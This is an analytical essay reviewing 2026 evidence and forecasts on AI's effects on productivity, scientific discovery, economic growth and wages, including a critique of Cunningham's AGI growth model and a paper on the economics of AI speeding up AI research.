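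If the repairer spends the afternoon fixing someone else's door, GDP ends up where it started, although the country now has two working doors instead of one. Nothing in the national accounts connects the extra door to AI.

More than 70% of messages are unrelated to work, so cases like this could be common. When the ChatGPT paper appeared, OpenAI also said that measures like GDP miss some of the value. This is a good reason not to treat weak GDP growth as proof that AI is useless. But the missing value can't explain weak growth in what businesses produce, because GDP counts the extra work that a law firm or a factory sells.

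### Aggregate productivity in 2026

US productivity has grown quickly by recent standards. Imas reports figures from March 2026 showing that output per hour rose by 2.8% over the previous year and by an average of 2.2% a year over the previous six. He had written earlier that AI's effects had yet to appear in the national data, but he changed his mind after a large upward revision to those data. He noted that Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former White House adviser who had been skeptical, now also saw a contribution from AI.

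Furman is more cautious than that suggests. In July he told a Chinese business outlet that AI had perhaps added half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019, Feng (2026) reported in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"). At the 2.1% annual growth Furman calculates, output per hour rose about 14% over that period, so AI would account for only a small part of the rise. In November, Furman (2026) wrote in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* that the signs of higher productivity were visible "if you squint" but "debatable and not large."

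The two economists agree that AI is probably raising productivity but disagree about how clearly the national data show it. Furman's caution seems better founded, because an effect of half a point spread over more than six years is too small to distinguish from normal fluctuations in productivity or from revisions to the data.

Timing is a further problem. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that most of the pickup in productivity came before generative AI had spread, and that most firms still used AI lightly or not at all. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Feng that TFP did not drive the growth in labor productivity in 2024 and 2025, and that TFP was falling in the 2026 data.

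The strongest evidence for Imas's side comes from a single sector, information. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that since generative AI arrived, productivity there has grown much faster than usual and much faster than in the economy as a whole. One would expect AI to affect this sector first, since it includes software companies. But those companies also sell AI, so their rising output partly reflects demand for the technology and doesn't necessarily mean that AI has made their workers more productive.

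The same distinction applies to the boom in data centers. Furman used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that building them had raised GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026, or 0.6% with the effects of the stock market boom. The increase comes from people and companies spending more, so it would have happened even if the data centers had not yet made anyone more productive. The calculation deliberately excludes any productivity gains.

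### The rate of discovery

Productivity statistics would also be slow to show AI's effect on research, because a discovery can take years to change what firms produce. In their August note, Cunningham and Rush therefore looked at discoveries directly. They collected public records in several fields and checked whether progress sped up around January 2026.

The clearest change was in software vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers can exploit. Maintainers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed 6 vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. AI found at least 18 of the 39. For cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, the count rose from 9 to 36 by late June.

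Finding more flaws does not avert proportionally more danger. Of the 15 cURL flaws that the records link to AI, 12 were low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. The security company VulnCheck found that new vulnerabilities rose by 45% in the first half of 2026 over the previous six months, but known cases of attackers exploiting them rose by only 10%. That gap may narrow, because attacks can come long after a disclosure. For now, the number of vulnerabilities found, similarly to the number of lines of code written, can grow faster than the benefit.

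The authors saw a likely acceleration in mathematics but had trouble measuring it. Monthly submissions of combinatorics papers to the preprint server arXiv roughly doubled between January and July, but the number of submissions is a poor measure of what the papers contain. A stricter test is to count solutions to famous problems on lists that mathematicians drew up before AI could solve them. Three had been solved with AI's help in 2026, which METR called weak evidence.

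The evidence for an acceleration is much stronger now. The note counted six of the seven Millennium Prize Problems as still open, so mathematicians had solved only one since the Clay Mathematics Institute selected them in 2000. Carollo and colleagues cite OpenAI's resolution this year of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, followed in November. Two solutions in one year are too few to estimate a rate, but calling an acceleration "likely" now seems too cautious.

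The authors examined seven long-running records of progress in optimizing algorithms, including the NanoGPT speedrun, and found no clear acceleration. The chess program Stockfish kept improving at about its usual pace, and AI had contributed one small speed increase. The lack of a clear acceleration puzzled them because other researchers had recently used AI to beat the best known results on all five optimization problems they tried, at little cost.

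They offer four possible explanations for the differences between fields:

- People may have spent more on AI in some fields. Anthropic, for example, pledged up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing vulnerabilities.
- Some kinds of discovery may be harder for AI, because of the nature of the problem or because developers have trained models less on it.
- Companies may keep some discoveries secret, especially ways to train AI more cheaply.
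- Poor data may hide an acceleration that has taken place.

Secrecy could well matter for AI training, but it is an unlikely explanation for Stockfish, whose code is public and whose improvements have little commercial value. Low spending would explain Stockfish better, but it fits the NanoGPT speedrun less well. The note quotes the AI researcher Jerry Tworek as saying that people have used a great many tokens (the units of text that AI models process) on the speedrun with little result, so difficulty probably plays some part.

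In 2025 Cunningham argued that AI will speed up science most in fields with hidden regularities, meaning patterns too complicated for people to spot. For example, no simple rule captures how a protein's sequence determines its shape, but a model trained on enough known structures can predict new ones. In a field where each case had its own explanation, training on more cases wouldn't help, and researchers would have to run an experiment every time.

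The argument fits vulnerabilities fairly well, since programmers make similar mistakes in very different programs. It might also explain Stockfish, if years of tuning have left only improvements peculiar to that program. But it is easy to find regularities in a field after AI has succeeded there. Mathematics shows the difficulty, since AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis but, when METR published its note, had contributed nothing to the best proven bound on how fast computers can multiply very large matrices. Forecasting with the argument would require a way to measure a field's regularities before AI is applied to it.

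## Forecasting growth and wages

In autumn 2025, Cunningham collected forecasts of excess growth, meaning annual growth attributed to AI on top of the trend without it. He put most economists at 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points and most AI insiders at 3 to 30. Six entries from his draft show the range: the estimates by Acemoglu, by Aghion and Bunel, by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, by the bank Goldman Sachs, by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, and by GATE, a model built by the research group Epoch AI.

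| Forecast | Excess growth (points a year) | What it assumes about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.07 | Firms automate 4.6% of tasks within ten years |
| Penn Wharton, 2025 | 0.15 | Savings on affected tasks rise from 25% to 40% over decades |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | 0.7–1.3 | Acemoglu's formula with higher inputs, or a boom like those from electricity and computers |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | 1.5 | Most firms adopt generative AI, without robots |
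| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | about 16 | AI can do all work within 20 years |
| GATE, 2025 | about 27 | Huge investment in computing automates most tasks within 20 years |

Cunningham lists the last two as 18 and 30, but these are total growth rates, which include the few points that would have happened anyway. The GATE figure is also a model's output under default settings. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, has said he does not expect 30% growth in the US over the next ten years.

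Cunningham said that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." Many economists model AI as a one-time shock in which a technology arrives, firms gradually adopt it, and growth returns to normal. AI insiders expect the technology to keep improving. Cunningham guessed that about half of a year's growth in AI use came from better models. If so, a forecast that counts only the spread of existing models would go wrong almost immediately. However, more use doesn't necessarily mean proportionally more value.

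Cunningham (2025), in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, a draft written after a conference on AI, promised his "very tentative best guesses". On growth and wages, he gave no figures of his own but cited other people's forecasts and called for more. He noted that forecasters on the website Metaculus expected rapid progress in AI but little change in the economy. They might each expect dramatic effects but disagree about when, which would make the average forecast look smooth. Investors didn't seem to expect much change either. If people thought they would soon be far richer, they would save less and borrow more, which should raise real interest rates, but those rates hadn't risen.

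### Can AGI arrive without fast growth?

The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that AI might add half a percentage point a year to growth, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy expects growth to stay on its usual trend of about 2% a year even with AGI. Cunningham objects that an extra half point a year for 20 years would leave output only about 10% higher. If labor earns two-thirds of income, a 16% larger workforce would produce the same gain without any new equipment. He finds it hard to see why machines that can do every job would add no more than that after two decades.

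This argument works only against someone who, like Cunningham, takes AGI to mean AI that can do every human task, including physical ones. In his 2026 draft *Taking AGI Literally*, he says he is unsure how much of the disagreement comes from differing definitions.

The draft then puts AGI into a standard growth model. It starts with 100 million AI workers, each equivalent to a person, and doubles their number every year. The starting figure is roughly the number of AI chips, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, that Cunningham thinks will exist in 2030. Output follows the Cobb–Douglas formula, in which labor and capital earn fixed shares of income:

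output = productivity × labor^(2/3) × capital^(1/3)

According to the draft, doubling labor each year raises GDP by a third each year, but the formula gives 2^(2/3) ≈ 1.59, or 59% more output. Multiplying the 100% increase by capital's share instead of labor's would produce the draft's figure. If capital also doubles, output doubles, and Cunningham expects this fairly soon because higher output pays for more investment.

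The slip understates his case, but he also overstates it by leaving out human workers. The US labor force is about 170 million, so going from 100 million AI workers to 200 million raises the total from 270 million to 370 million. Output rises by about 23% if capital stays the same. The total workforce doesn't come close to doubling each year until the fourth or fifth year.

Cunningham also expects TFP growth to speed up. In a model by the economist Charles Jones, long-run TFP growth is proportional to growth in research labor, so Cunningham says that raising research labor growth from 5% to 100% a year would make TFP grow 20 times as fast. With compounding, the ratio is closer to 14. Jones's result is also for long-run growth, which the economy could take a long time to reach.

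The most important assumption is that one chip equals one worker. A chip can't lay bricks, so AI workers would need robots to do everything people do, and those robots would have to be built. If the number of chips doubles every year and the number of robots doesn't, AI labor will become abundant in offices long before it does on building sites.

### Objections to the AGI model

To address the objection that businesses take decades to absorb a new technology, Cunningham assumes a lag with a half-life of 20 years, so that each year the economy closes only 3.5% of the gap between its actual and potential output. If potential output doubles every year from a starting value of 1, it reaches 32 after five years, while actual output reaches about 2.9. Actual output grows 3.5% in the first year, 10% in the second and 56% in the fifth, and its growth rate continues to rise toward 100%.

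So the reply works on its own assumptions. If capital doesn't grow and potential output rises by 59% a year, actual output still reaches about 1.7 after five years. The argument depends on the rule that the economy always closes the same fraction of the gap. As the gap widens, firms have to absorb more new technology each year, and in the fifth year they add more output than the whole economy produced at the start. If there is a limit to how quickly firms can reorganize or builders can put up factories and power stations, the lag would hold back growth for much longer.

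Regulation could also slow growth. Cunningham replies that rules would have to hold output much further below its potential than they do now, and that the rewards for evading them would be enormous. That seems right about software but less so about power stations, which would be hard to build without regulators noticing.

Another objection is that bottlenecks will limit growth. If a product needs ten steps and AI does nine, the people doing the tenth limit how much can be made. Cunningham answers that if a step still needs people, AGI hasn't arrived. This is true by his definition, but it changes the question to when AGI will arrive, and it doesn't address bottlenecks other than people. He accepts that land, energy and minerals must eventually limit growth, but doesn't estimate when.

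People may also prefer to get some services, such as teaching or therapy, from other people, even if a machine does them equally well. Cunningham thinks this preference affects how much income goes to workers but not the output of everything else, which still doubles every year. He adds that for 200 years people have moved the other way, from local tailors and musicians to factory clothes and recordings.

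His reply is more convincing about output than about GDP. If 95% of spending went to human services whose quantity stayed fixed, doubling everything else would raise real GDP by only about 4%. This example assumes an extreme preference for human services, but it shows how measured growth could look ordinary while machine output doubled every year.

At OpenAI, Cunningham used to say that the modest demand for online freelancers showed that artificial labor would not be worth much. He now thinks demand is modest because of the quality of the work on offer, since many people do their jobs entirely over the internet and are paid well.

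### What experts forecast

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. They also asked for forecasts assuming "rapid" progress, in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and does them as cheaply and reliably as people.

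Even under that assumption, the median economist forecast GDP growth of 3.5% a year in 2045–2049, compared with 4.0% for superforecasters and 5.3% for AI experts. Without the assumption, the economists' forecast was 2.5%. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, reports that the economists cited the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity, shortages of energy and chips, and aging populations. Some also pointed out that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth.

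Cunningham finds these answers hard to understand. The rapid scenario looks to him like AGI by 2030, with 20 more years of progress to follow, yet the economists forecast only about 1.5 percentage points more growth than under slow progress. Some people told him that AGI might shrink the economy as well as expand it. He replied that the pessimistic end of the forecasts should then be lower under rapid progress, but it isn't. For 2025–2029, the median economist's 10th-percentile growth forecast was 1.2% under rapid progress and 1.0% overall.

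But AI that can do "most tasks" could still leave people a few that are bottlenecks. By Cunningham's own account, a world with such bottlenecks doesn't have AGI, so an economist could accept his model and still forecast 3.5%.

The survey challenges his diagnosis more directly. Karger and colleagues attributed 16.1% of the variation in economists' forecasts of GDP growth by 2030 to disagreement about what a given level of AI would do to the economy, and 0.3% to disagreement about how capable AI would become. Most of the rest was each forecaster's own uncertainty.

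The 0.3% figure is less striking than it looks, because disagreement about AI can't change forecasts much among people who all expect AI to have a small effect. An economist at the 75th percentile gave rapid progress a 20% chance, and one at the 25th percentile gave it about 7%. If rapid progress adds about one point to growth, that difference changes the overall forecast by only 0.13 points. The survey also bundled many abilities into each scenario. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have imagined different levels of AI under the same label, but they think the effect was limited.

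Even so, Cunningham's diagnosis implies that economists would forecast explosive growth if they accepted the insiders' view of AI. They didn't forecast it when the survey asked them to assume something close to that view. Some may have stayed too close to the historical data that the survey displayed, but the AI experts saw the same data and also forecast far less growth than the insiders in his collection. So there is a real disagreement about economics, and newer evidence about AI may not resolve it. A separate panel in February 2026 thought rapid progress more likely than the survey's respondents had, but its economic forecasts were much the same.

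### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI improves AI, capabilities could advance much faster than any of these forecasters assume. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which first appeared in July 2026, Cunningham, Althoff, Whitfill and six colleagues ask when this would lead to a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even without more researchers or chips.

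The calculation starts with algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing it takes to train a model of a given ability. Efficiency and research effort (people and computing combined) have both roughly tripled each year. So tripling efficiency again within a year seems to take about three times as much effort as it did the year before.

Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For better AI to supply all the extra effort, those seven points must roughly triple research productivity, an increase of about 15% per point. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7.

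The best available estimate of the actual gain is about 9% per index point, which is below the threshold. Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive, and the index had risen 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. A 9% gain per point compounds to about a fourfold gain over 16 points (1.09^16 ≈ 4).

The comparison depends heavily on which estimates are used. One estimate listed in the paper has algorithmic efficiency rising tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7% and make the 9% gain enough. But the fourfold figure is a self-report, which the authors think is very likely too high, and it describes people's work rather than all of research. Another estimate puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing models, and weighting the gain by that share reduces it to about 3% per point. The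 loop is therefore probably still too weak to sustain itself, but according to the paper the gain per point has been rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate the current gain.

An acceleration could also be short-lived. If software already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double its speed. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples, starting with the low-hanging ones. Researchers may also run short of good data, or of computing power for experiments.

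The paper's most important distinction for economic growth is between narrow and broad capabilities. AI could become extremely good at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the results, without becoming much better at managing a hospital. AI research would then accelerate while GDP hardly changed. Cunningham and his co-authors think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, though it might produce methods that help in other areas. In a note on the paper (METR 2026), Whitfill and Cunningham called the numbers a "very loose" first draft and said they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration."

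### Wages

Fast growth doesn't guarantee high wages. In Cunningham's model, doubling labor while capital stays fixed raises output by 59%, so output per worker falls by 21%, and wages fall with it. If capital then doubles too, wages return to where they started, and any lasting rise has to come from better technology.

The optimistic case relies on comparative advantage. Even if AI is better than people at everything, computing power is limited, and its owners will use it where it earns most. Suppose the tax preparer earns $50 an hour, and a chip that could do her work earns $500 an hour designing drugs. Nobody will move the chip from drug design to tax returns, so she keeps her job. But if companies build so many chips that an hour of one costs $5, she can't charge more than $5 for the same work.

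*We Won't be Missed* (2025), by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, reaches a similar result for the long run. Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which growth depends on, from supplementary work, which growth can continue without. In his model, AI takes over all the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. Wages approach the value of the computing power needed to replace the workers. Labor's share of GDP falls toward zero even if wages don't fall, because the economy grows so much larger than total wages.

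Restrepo's result assumes that output eventually grows in proportion to computing power and labor. Under that assumption, adding chips doesn't make the next chip less valuable, so wages have a floor. The level of that floor depends on how much computing power it takes to replace a person.

Cunningham's counterexample is a model with two inputs, land and labor, in which AI adds to the supply of labor. The amount of land is fixed, so as workers are added, human or AI, each has less land to work with and produces less. Wages fall and landowners get richer. If land earns a third of income, wages fall 21% each time the labor supply doubles, the same as with fixed capital. But land, unlike capital, can't increase to match the labor supply, so wages keep falling and are down 90% after ten doublings.

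That model assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for people, that land can't grow, and that technology doesn't improve. Its result depends largely on the last assumption. Land earns far less than a third of income in a rich country. If its share were 10% and capital kept pace with labor, TFP growth of a little over 7% a year would keep wages from falling. Cunningham's argument about research implies faster TFP growth than that, so his growth model, taken at face value, predicts rising wages. Better technology wouldn't change the price of land relative to labor in such a model, though. An hour's wage would buy half as much land each time the labor supply doubled, which would be a serious problem for anyone who rents a home.

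Wages could also rise before they fall. While some tasks still require people, those people are scarce and can charge more. GATE predicts a large rise in wages followed by a collapse at some point after full automation, and Korinek and Suh's main scenario ends with wages down by about 85%. In Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, which is based on a 2026 model by Korinek and others, wages stay flat or rise as long as growth is no more than about twice its normal rate. In its faster scenarios, society is much richer but knowledge workers do worse.

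The economists in the 2026 survey expect a much milder outcome. Under rapid AI progress, they forecast that labor's share of output would fall from about 55% to 45% by 2050. Median household income would still be $100,000 in today's money, compared with about $93,000 in their overall forecast. AI experts forecast a labor share of 40% and a median income of $95,000.
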